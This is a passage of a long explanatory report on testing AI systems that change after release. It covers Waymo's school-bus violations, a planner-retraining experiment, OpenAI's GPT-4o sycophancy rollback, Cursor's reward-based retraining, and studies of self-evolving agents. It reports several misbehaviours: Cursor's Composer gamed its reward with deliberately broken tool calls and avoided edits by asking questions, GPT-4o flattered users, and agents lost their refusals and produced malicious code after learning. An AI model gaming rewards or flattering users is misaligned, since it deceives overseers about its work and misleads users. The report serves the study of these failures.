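On 12 January, the car's software correctly stopped the car and requested help when it was uncertain. A test that covered only the software might have counted this as a success. The violation happened because the uncertain software sent a yes-or-no question, a person answered it incorrectly, and a rule let the car act on the answer. NHTSA's request for information also extends beyond the car's software, defining the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle".

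A test suite for the whole system would therefore need scenarios in which the assistant answers wrongly, answers late or sees a poor image. Testers could measure how often assistants misjudge a bus's signals, and check whether the car stays stopped when its own cameras contradict the assistant's answer. They would have to repeat these tests whenever the wording of the question or the assistants' training changed, even if the driving software stayed the same.

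The number of cars asking for help at once also matters. During a blackout on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars asked remote assistants to confirm that they could cross intersections with dark traffic signals. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed, while the cars were designed to wait for a reply. A trial with one car and one attentive assistant would not reveal this delay.

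### Keeping cars away from the buses

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This remedy did not depend on new software working. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept its cars running.

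In two recalls in 2026, Waymo did restrict where or when its cars drive while it worked on a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after discovering that cars might enter standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving when cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones there. Each restriction removed the dangerous scenario from the operating domain, or at least made it rarer, before anyone had shown that new software could handle it.

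The hours that Austin wanted to exclude add up to more than eight a day and include both rush hours, so excluding them would have meant losing many trips. Koopman suggests options that would lose fewer, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or steering the cars away from school buses with the apps that track them.

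## Retesting a driving model after every update: the ContinualDrive experiment

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) compared how two research planners handled the same scenarios before and after updates. A planner is the part of an automated vehicle that uses a map, a route and the positions of other road users to choose the path to drive. The researchers updated each planner seven times, each time on a different group of scenarios, and retested the resulting versions. They wanted to know whether an updated planner drives better than the one first deployed, and which scenarios it fails that the first one passed. Waymo has not published this kind of comparison for the release that sent its cars past school buses.

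### Seven groups and four ways to update

The scenarios come from nuPlan, a collection of about 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. The researchers divided 413,939 training samples into seven groups, such as "following lane with lead" and "waiting for pedestrian to cross". In each update, a planner learned to imitate the human drivers in one group. They used an eighth group, high-speed driving, only for testing.

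The researchers trained the first version of PlanTF themselves on 300,000 samples. For Diffusion Planner, which turns random noise into a path in ten steps, they started from the weights its developers had published.

Training a network on new material can damage what it already does well. The researchers compared four methods, two of which are meant to limit this damage:

- Full fine-tuning changes all of the planner's weights.
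- Adapters are small modules added to the network. Only they change, and they have at most 1.6% as many weights as the planner.
- Replay also trains adapters, but mixes in 512 stored samples from each group the planner has already learned.
- Projection also trains adapters, but removes the part of each correction that would most disturb the planner's handling of earlier groups.

Replay and projection protect only the groups learned since deployment. Neither method uses any of the data from the planner's original training.

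Each planner went through each method three times, for a total of 24 runs. Two of the three runs used the same order with different random seeds, and the third reversed that order.

### Predicting a path and driving it

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and predicts a path, and testers measure how far that path is from the human driver's. The car never follows the prediction. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so each decision affects what it faces next. If a planner always steers slightly too far left, an open-loop test records a series of small errors, but in a closed-loop test the errors can add up until the car leaves the road.

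The closed-loop panel has 64 scenarios, each 20 seconds long. Eight come from each of the seven training groups and eight from high-speed driving. In each scenario, the planner gets a driving score from 0 to 1 and either passes or fails. To pass, it must cause no collision, stay in the drivable area, drive in the correct direction and make at least a fifth of the expected progress.

The researchers ran the panel with two kinds of traffic. In the first, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the second, vehicles adjust their speed using a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives results with recorded traffic for one order and one seed. Its last column comes from a larger panel of 720 scenarios, 630 of them in the seven training groups.

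| Planner and method | Score, 56 scenarios | Passes lost | Passes gained | Score, 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF as deployed | 0.528 | | | 0.551 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 | 0.310 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 | 4 | 0.434 |
| Replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 | 0.496 |
| Projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion Planner as deployed | 0.823 | | | 0.851 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 | 0.538 |
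| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 | 0.330 |
| Replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 | 0.820 |
| Projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 | 0.829 |

No method measurably improved on the deployed planner. Li and colleagues count a version as better only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above zero. They calculated 96 such intervals for the final versions, covering driving score and pass rate in two kinds of traffic for each of 24 runs. None was entirely above zero, and 38 were entirely below.

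A panel of 56 scenarios can miss a modest improvement because it reliably detects only changes in the driving score of at least about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers added the larger panel for this reason. All eight final versions they tested on it scored below the deployed planner, including the two versions of Diffusion Planner that had seemed slightly better. These results have no confidence intervals, and the scenarios come from the same pool as the original 64, but the results make it less likely that the smaller panel missed an improvement.

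Learning the groups one after another explains much of the damage. When the researchers trained on all seven together, PlanTF with full fine-tuning reached 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters reached 0.822 instead of 0.318. Even so, none of these versions scored higher than its deployed planner. LoRA, which also trains a small number of added weights, came closest to an exception. With recorded traffic, four of its 18 runs ended at the deployed score or above it by at most 0.022, a difference too small for the panel to detect.

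### Nine scenarios behind one average

PlanTF with replay fell from 0.528 to 0.454. The confidence interval for this change runs from −0.182 to +0.036, so the official verdict is "no detectable change". The pass counts are more informative. The deployed planner passed 32 of the 56 scenarios. The final version failed 9 of those and passed 5 that the deployed planner had failed:

32 − 9 + 5 = 28 passes

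The pass rate therefore dropped from 57% to 50%, a net loss of four scenarios. After the last update, the model failed 9 of the 32 scenarios it had originally passed, or 28%, but gains on other scenarios offset more than half of these losses. Counting the intermediate versions, 23 of the 32 scenarios failed after at least one of the seven updates.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in image recognition. They called such regressions "negative flips" and argued that avoiding inconsistencies between versions can matter as much as reducing overall error. The driving researchers count pass-to-fail changes in the same way, always using the deployed planner as the baseline.

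Some of these changes are due to chance in training. Two replay runs of PlanTF that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 6 of the 56 scenarios, while 14 changed between the deployed and final versions. With projection, the two seeds disagreed on 13 scenarios and only 12 had changed since deployment, so those changes are weak evidence about the method. They still matter to anyone releasing that version. The simulator gave identical results every time the researchers repeated a test of a deployed planner, so a lost scenario is a real failure of the version tested.

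### When the paths improve and the driving gets worse

With replay, PlanTF's predicted paths came 1.5 metres closer to the human ones on average in open-loop tests, but its driving score fell in closed-loop tests. In 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, the final version did better than the deployed planner on the main open-loop test, but in all 12 it did worse on every closed-loop measure. A company that released an update whenever the open-loop error fell would have released those six, each of which failed between 7 and 12 of the 32 scenarios that PlanTF used to pass.

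The conflict between the two kinds of test was already known. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat the best learned planners in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that a simulated drive can reach situations that were never in the training data. An open-loop test avoids them because the human driver's choices determine every scene, but it can penalize a good decision. If the human overtook a cyclist and the planner waits behind, the planner's path differs from the human's by many metres and is marked as wrong, although waiting may be just as safe.

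Better open-loop measures reduce the gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving models and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a closed-loop score and an open-loop score that accounts for safety and progress. Some models still ranked differently on the two scores, and eight models is a small sample. Earlier work had found no reliable correlation between closed-loop performance and plain distance from the human path.

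In the ContinualDrive experiment, plain distance flagged all four runs in which Diffusion Planner's driving collapsed. It is therefore useful as a low-compute alarm after every update, but a good result is not enough to justify a release.

Closed-loop tests also have faults. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the standard software for Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark, can replace a model's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route, in which case the score partly reflects the test software. In the ContinualDrive experiment, the two kinds of simulated traffic led to different verdicts in 12 of 48 comparisons with the deployed planner, so those verdicts depended on how the other cars behaved. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test based on real recordings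 and one in which the traffic reacts.

### Compared with which version?

Researchers who study continual learning usually measure forgetting from the moment a model has just learned a task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the common measure, backward transfer, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Let Q(k, j) be the score after k updates on the group that the planner learns in update j. Q(0, j) is then the deployed planner's score on that group, and Q(j, j) is the score just after learning it. With seven groups:

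change at learning = average over all seven groups of [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)]

backward transfer = average over the first six groups of [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)]

final change = average over all seven groups of [Q(7, j) − Q(0, j)]

For each group, the final change is the change up to the moment of learning plus the change afterwards. The seventh group has no "afterwards", so only six groups contribute to the second part, but the average is still over seven. This gives:

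final change = change at learning + 6/7 × backward transfer

Suppose the deployed planner scores 0.60 on the fifth group. The first four updates lower this score to 0.40, training on the fifth group raises it to 0.45, and it stays there. Backward transfer for the group is zero because it measures only changes after the planner has trained on that group, even though the planner now scores 0.15 lower than it did at deployment.

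This is close to what happened to PlanTF. Averaged over its 12 runs with recorded traffic, the driving score had already changed by −0.130 at the moment of learning, and backward transfer was only −0.007. The formula gives −0.130 + 6/7 × (−0.007) = −0.136, which matches the published final change of −0.135 apart from rounding. Anyone who looked only at backward transfer would conclude that PlanTF had forgotten almost nothing. Another common measure, which subtracts the final score from the best score since learning, misses the same loss because it also starts at the moment of learning.

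Even after that moment, many individual results changed while the average stayed stable. Backward transfer for the 12 runs is based on 576 comparisons, each comparing one scenario's result before and after the later updates. In 116 of them a pass became a failure, and in 117 a failure became a pass.

A company that compares each release only with the one before could mistake a partial recovery for progress. The last update of PlanTF with adapters raised its driving score by 0.179 over the previous version, but the score was still 0.150 below that of the planner first deployed, because earlier updates had lowered it by more than the last one restored.

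Backward transfer also omits any skill the planner wasn't trained on during the updates, such as high-speed driving. Diffusion Planner passed all eight high-speed scenarios when deployed. After full fine-tuning on the seven other groups, it passed three, and with adapters alone it passed one. With replay or projection it still passed all eight.

### The last version, the average or the worst

If every update goes into service, people also ride with the intermediate versions. PlanTF with adapters ended at 0.378 but had scored 0.198 after its sixth update, a low point that the final score does not show.

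The best-looking method can also depend on whether the comparison uses final scores or averages over all seven versions. For Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning finished 0.220 ahead of adapters but averaged 0.054 behind, although this reversal is statistically borderline. The model trained with adapters had driven well until its last update, while the fully fine-tuned model had been getting worse since early on. For PlanTF, the final scores showed no clear difference between replay and adapters, but the averages did, with replay 0.068 ahead.

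### One bad update

The adapter version of Diffusion Planner failed because of a single group, "stationary in traffic". When this group came last, training on it increased the average error of the predicted paths for the other six groups by 8.2 metres. The increase was 9.3 metres when it came first and, in an additional set of runs, 9.9 metres when it came fourth. In these last two cases, the next update reversed most of the increase.

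Whether the final score showed the problem therefore depended on the order. With the stationary group last, replay finished 0.510 ahead of adapters with one seed and 0.460 ahead with the other. In reverse order the lead was 0.011, too small to detect. Replay had no stored samples at the first update, so it could not prevent the damage there, and both methods then had six more updates to recover. A researcher who tried only one order would either recommend replay strongly or see no reason to use it, depending on which order it was.

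Such reversals were common. Of 83 comparisons of whether one method beat another, only 9 held up under both a new seed and a reversed order. The order mattered much more than the seed.

The way Li and colleagues trained the model may have partly caused the collapse. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average over many training steps, but they did not maintain such an average during the updates. They did not test whether doing so would have prevented the collapse.

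### What the group names leave out

The names of the groups are a poor guide to their contents. They come from an older scheme that assigned each type of nuPlan scene to one group. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples carried the scenario type in the group's name:

| Group | Training samples of the named type |
|---|---|
| Starting straight through a traffic-light intersection | 0.001% |
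| Following lane with lead | 0.65% |
| High lateral acceleration | 99.16% |
| Near multiple vehicles | 74.15% |
| Waiting for pedestrian to cross | 3.69% |
| Traversing pickup and drop-off area | 0% |
| Stationary in traffic | 4.00% |

In the "following lane with lead" group, 92.8% of the training samples had no vehicle ahead to follow. The training samples in the pickup and drop-off group were all car-park scenes, but nearly all its test samples showed real pickup and drop-off areas. None of the eight closed-loop scenarios for "waiting for pedestrian to cross" carried that label.

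Li and colleagues disclose this and treat the groups as mixtures rather than driving skills. The before-and-after comparisons remain valid because each version faced the same scenarios, but they cannot show whether an update made a planner better or worse at waiting for pedestrians. Counting group names would also overstate the panel's coverage, because a group's scenarios may not contain the situation it is named for.

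### How far the results reach

The researchers simulated the stream of updates by regrouping old recordings. They had no new data from a fleet, and the groups did not follow the order in which the recordings were collected. They also trained the model offline, so the experiment covers released updates but not learning on the road.

The experiment tested only planning. Each planner received the positions of other road users from the logs, so the experiment could not detect an update that made a car worse at recognizing pedestrians. It covered two planners, and no vehicle fleet ever used the version of PlanTF that served as the deployed checkpoint. The small panel is also narrow in other ways. For example, 28 of its 64 scenarios come from recordings made on one day in July 2021.

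Updating a planner could still help, despite the lack of improvement in this experiment. The researchers used a fixed training recipe and kept the last version from each update, even if an earlier one drove better. A company would adjust the recipe, reject bad versions and choose its data differently. *DTCCL* (2025) describes a system for automated buses that learns from disengagements, when automated driving breaks off in a difficult situation. Such data concentrates on the planner's weaknesses, but training directly on a few such events often makes updates unstable, according to the same paper.

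Li and colleagues present the reversed verdicts as proof that reversals can happen, but they don't estimate how often they would occur elsewhere. These cases are enough to show that a claim such as "the update improved driving" is incomplete unless the people making it say how they measured the improvement.

### Rules for reporting an update

The researchers propose seven rules for anyone who publishes results on updated planners:

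1. Decide with closed-loop tests, and use open-loop tests to detect collapse.
2. Compare with the deployed version and count the scenarios that went from pass to fail, alongside the number that differ between two training seeds.
3. Report the final version, the average over all versions and the worst one.
4. Repeat the updates with several seeds and several orders, including one that is not simply a reversal.
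5. Keep one group of scenarios for testing only.
6. State how much training, memory and extra machinery each method used.
7. Disclose what the groups contain, which of them the deployed planner had already trained on, and the settings used to run it.

The second rule is the most useful outside research, since any developer who keeps the old test results can apply it. It requires running the same scenarios on both versions, and the list of failures shows engineers where to look. The rules set no limit on lost scenarios. A simple count also gives every failure the same weight, whether the car hits a pedestrian or barely moves for 20 seconds. Before releasing an update, someone still has to review each failure and decide whether it is acceptable.

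## Assistants retrained on user feedback: GPT-4o and Cursor

The planners in the ContinualDrive experiment learned from recordings of human drivers. Developers of AI assistants can also train a model on how people react to it, such as whether they click thumbs-up or keep the code it wrote. In April 2025, OpenAI added such reactions to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI assistants, routinely retrains its models on users' reactions and can release several versions a day.

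### Why GPT-4o began to flatter

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in one model. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

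An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to quit a job on impulse. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that measure approval score them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favor it.

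OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users click to rate an answer just after reading it, long before they know whether following its advice, such as to quit a job, was a good idea.

### Four kinds of checks

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
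|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They mostly concerned malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | It measured clicks, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

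The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks will probably get more of them in an A/B test too, whether its answers are better or only more flattering.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the launch tests had a gap in requirements coverage. Someone could have found this gap by comparing the Model Spec with the list of launch tests, without running the model.

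Another cause, harder to foresee, was a context shift. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This shift made an existing gap in the tests more dangerous.

The experts' doubts were the only warning before launch, but they were vague, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions and released the update. It now says that decision was wrong.

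### The rollback and later tests

OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try them before release.

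OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. The test used a fixed set of messages that resemble real use and could provoke a bad response. In early live trials, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to satisfy the scoring method as well as to flatter less. The live results are better evidence that users met less flattery, though they also depend on how OpenAI identifies it.

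OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, for which OpenAI created further test sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI soon reported that GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on the emotional reliance tests than the October version, although the faster of the two GPT-5.1 models still did better than the August version. Whether that model had improved therefore depended on the baseline, as it did for the driving planners. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with this regression, so testing for a behavior does not guarantee that a worse result will stop a launch.

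Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that safety evaluations generally have insufficient coverage and do not represent real use. Their remedy is to replay past conversations and have the new model write the next response. Replays that included requests for personal advice would have tested the April update in the right situations, but someone would still have had to check the responses for sycophancy. Because the new model writes only one response, a replay also cannot show how a flattering model affects a conversation over many turns.

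### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

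expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore higher if it makes a suggestion when p is above 25% and shows nothing when p is below 25%. The training method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, because data from an older version would give a misleading estimate of how to improve it. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

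The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 30. So most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. The acceptance rate does not measure whether the accepted code was correct. Jackson and colleagues describe no test between Tab's training and its release, though Cursor may run one.

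Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can edit many files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. The training adjusts all the model's weights.
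4. Cursor runs its test suites on the new version to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster. Cursor published these figures without margins of error.

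### The tests before each Composer release

The main suite in step 4 is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public coding test. The instructions are also shorter and vaguer, as they often are in practice. Cursor runs the suite several times to reduce the effect of chance and updates the tasks as usage changes.

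Cursor's Lee Robinson says in the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026) that most CursorBench tasks come from the company's own codebase. The benchmark may therefore miss failures that affect other users, such as a customer who maintains old banking software.

Cursor also has separate behavioral tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions and responds to interruptions, whether it avoids editing code when someone has only asked a question, and how good its code is. Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench among the suites they run before each release, so it is unclear which of the other tests run in the five-hour cycle.

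After release, Cursor relies on monitoring. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe tracking how much of the agent's code users keep and using a language model to judge from their replies whether they are satisfied. A user who pastes in an error message, for example, is probably not satisfied, unlike one who moves on to the next feature. Automatic alerts warn engineers of unusual rises in tool errors.

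### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20%. Trying the task then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call effectively has a reward of 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

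In the second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. Asking is right when a request is unclear, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and its editing rate began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

A test for excessive editing would not have caught the second problem, because a model that rarely edits would do well on it. CursorBench would eventually have caught it, since its tasks require edits, but a model that declined gradually could pass many checks first. If each update lowered the editing rate by half a percentage point, a comparison with the previous version might never show a significant regression. After 40 updates, or a little over eight days, the rate would be 20 points lower. Comparing every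 version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline sooner.

### How many scenarios fit in two hours

Suppose a company updates a coding agent every two hours, about as often as Cursor updates Tab, and reserves 30 minutes of each cycle for testing. It has 100 machines, each test run takes 10 minutes, and each scenario needs three runs because results vary. These figures are illustrative. Each machine completes three runs, so:

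scenarios tested = 100 machines × 3 runs ÷ 3 runs per scenario = 100

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Scenarios tested |
|---|---|
| 200 machines | 200 |
| One run per scenario | 300 |
| Five-hour cycle, with 75 minutes for testing | 233 |
| Runs of 20 minutes | 33 |
| Runs of 37 minutes | 0 |

The last row is realistic for current agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model, which Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, averages 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1. At an assumed 20 seconds per step, that is about 37 minutes per task. Adding machines would allow more runs at once but would not shorten any run. Long scenarios would therefore be the first to drop out of the suite, which would then miss any failures that appear only late in a session.

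Money is another limit. A Grok 4.7 task costs $10.19 on average, so 300 such runs would cost about $3,060 per version, or $36,700 a day at twelve versions a day.

The company could run a larger suite in the background, but if it took a day, twelve newer versions would have been released by the time it finished. It could also run only the scenarios that an update is likely to affect. This is difficult when training changes all the weights, because nobody knows in advance which behaviors will change. Slower releases would leave more time for tests, but the training would use older data. Jackson and colleagues say this makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behavior too far.

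Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If the company in the example had to test 50 such versions in the same 30 minutes, it could run two scenarios on each.

By April 2025, OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. That left time for a sycophancy test, but the launch process didn't include one. Cursor releases updates more often, so each new class of scenarios takes testing time from the others unless the company pays for more machines.

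### The case for learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should accept such difficulties and let a system trained by reinforcement learning keep learning after release if it still receives a usable measure of its performance and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They give four reasons why a fixed system falls behind: its own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions change, people's goals change, and situations arise that nobody included in training.

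Cursor Tab is one of their examples. Another is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which has learned from live results since 2021 and brings in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Both are successful by commercial measures, but these provide little information about rare harms.

Behdin and colleagues also want validation to continue after release, with developers monitoring performance and safety limits, watching for changes in the situations the system encounters, and keeping a fallback version ready. They consider the objection that a fixed system is safer because developers can test it thoroughly, and reply that such a system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to retrain it, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against never updating a system, but a weaker one against updating it every few months after thorough tests, which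 would reduce the risk of it getting worse while leaving time to look for failures.

Their argument applies only if the performance measure is trustworthy, as they acknowledge. They count click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, but thumbs-up clicks were also real user feedback, and training on them helped make GPT-4o worse.

### When users become the test

When developers validate a system in use, its users become part of the test. Lyft's passengers took part in an experiment when the company compared matching methods by alternating between them in live service. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor write that each attempt by the model to exploit the reward "essentially becomes a bug report", because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model cheats.

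Live use reveals faults that a suite would miss. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 randomly chosen test requests. In two hours of Tab's traffic, it would occur about 3,300 times. Engineers could detect it quickly if users reacted to it, but by then thousands of people might have encountered it.

How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is and whether users notice it. A programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a second, and code that doesn't run produces an error message. But someone whose chatbot encourages them to stop seeing their family may give it a thumbs-up, since the A/B test of GPT-4o shows that users can approve of behavior that a developer needs them to report.

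Opt-in trials such as OpenAI's alpha phase at least let people choose to take part, although volunteers may not use a chatbot as a person in distress would. Returning to an earlier version limits how long a fault lasts once someone has noticed it, but frequent updates make it harder to choose which version to restore. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o and could return to the previous version. A system updated every five hours can go through 14 versions in that time, and if the fault developed gradually, the previous version would have it too.

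## Agents that change themselves through memory, tools and training

When OpenAI or Cursor releases a new version, every user gets the same model, so one set of tests applies to everyone. An agent that takes notes, builds its own tools or trains on its own work can change without a release. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on such agents before and after learning. They use "misevolution" to mean learning that leads an agent to undesirable or harmful behavior that nobody intended.

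Attackers can also change an agent, for example by planting false memories. One of the experiments simulated such an attack by offering agents outside software with hidden malicious code. In the others, the agents changed through ordinary work. Many of the safety tests consist of harmful requests, but the agents had learned only from harmless tasks.

### Four routes of change

An agent can train its own model, store memories of what worked, write tools for later use, or rearrange its workflow, the steps that lead to an answer. Only the first route changes the weights. For three of the routes, Shao and colleagues used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The counts follow from their published percentages:

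| Route and model | What happened between the tests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | It trained on coding tasks it had set itself | 50 | 1 |
| Memory: Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights | It stored strategies from fixing software bugs | 159 | 87 |
| Workflow: Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | A program searched for the steps that solved the most coding problems | 58 | 9 |

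The self-trained coder was trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between inventing tasks and solving them. Four models trained this way also gave fewer safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests; their safe-answer rates fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5%. The rate rose in eight of ten kinds of situation and fell in one. Other researchers had already trained and published most of these models, so a developer could have tested them before release.

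In the memory experiment, an agent called SE-Agent worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies, while its weights stayed the same. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In about a quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded in producing working malware.

The winning workflow generated three answers and chose the best. Although this looked harmless, the most complete answer to a malicious request may be the most dangerous. In one case, the workflow chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The extra attempts may explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of ending in refusal, all three would do so about 5% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request are not independent.

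To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, and in the second it unpacks an archive that could contain a file addressed to a protected system folder. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients. The study does not report how often agents without a stored tool fail the second task, so it is unclear how much of the risk comes from reuse.

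### Harmless experience, riskier agents

SE-Agent's prompt was one line long before it learned and much longer afterwards, and the added length alone could have weakened its refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in agents that gathered experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks before learning, 51% afterwards, and 38% when its memories were replaced with extra instructions of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than their length.

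The memories described how to finish tasks and contained nothing about when to refuse. A household robot that remembers how to light a stove, for example, could use the same steps when someone asks it to start a fire. In simulations of up to 800 steps, the agents did not become as safe as they had been originally. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests more often.

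Testing an agent's memory over months is also difficult because the situations the agent meets change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an employee's mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's privacy and other safety violations accumulated as the company neared collapse, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive, a change called context shift.

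To isolate behavioral drift, the researchers saved the memory at intervals and tested the model on the same 40 questions with each saved copy, without adding the questions to memory. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved. In two simulated offices, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% for several memory designs that search the whole history, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favors recent messages. The researchers had selected questions that caused violations in a pilot, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

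### One well-rated refund

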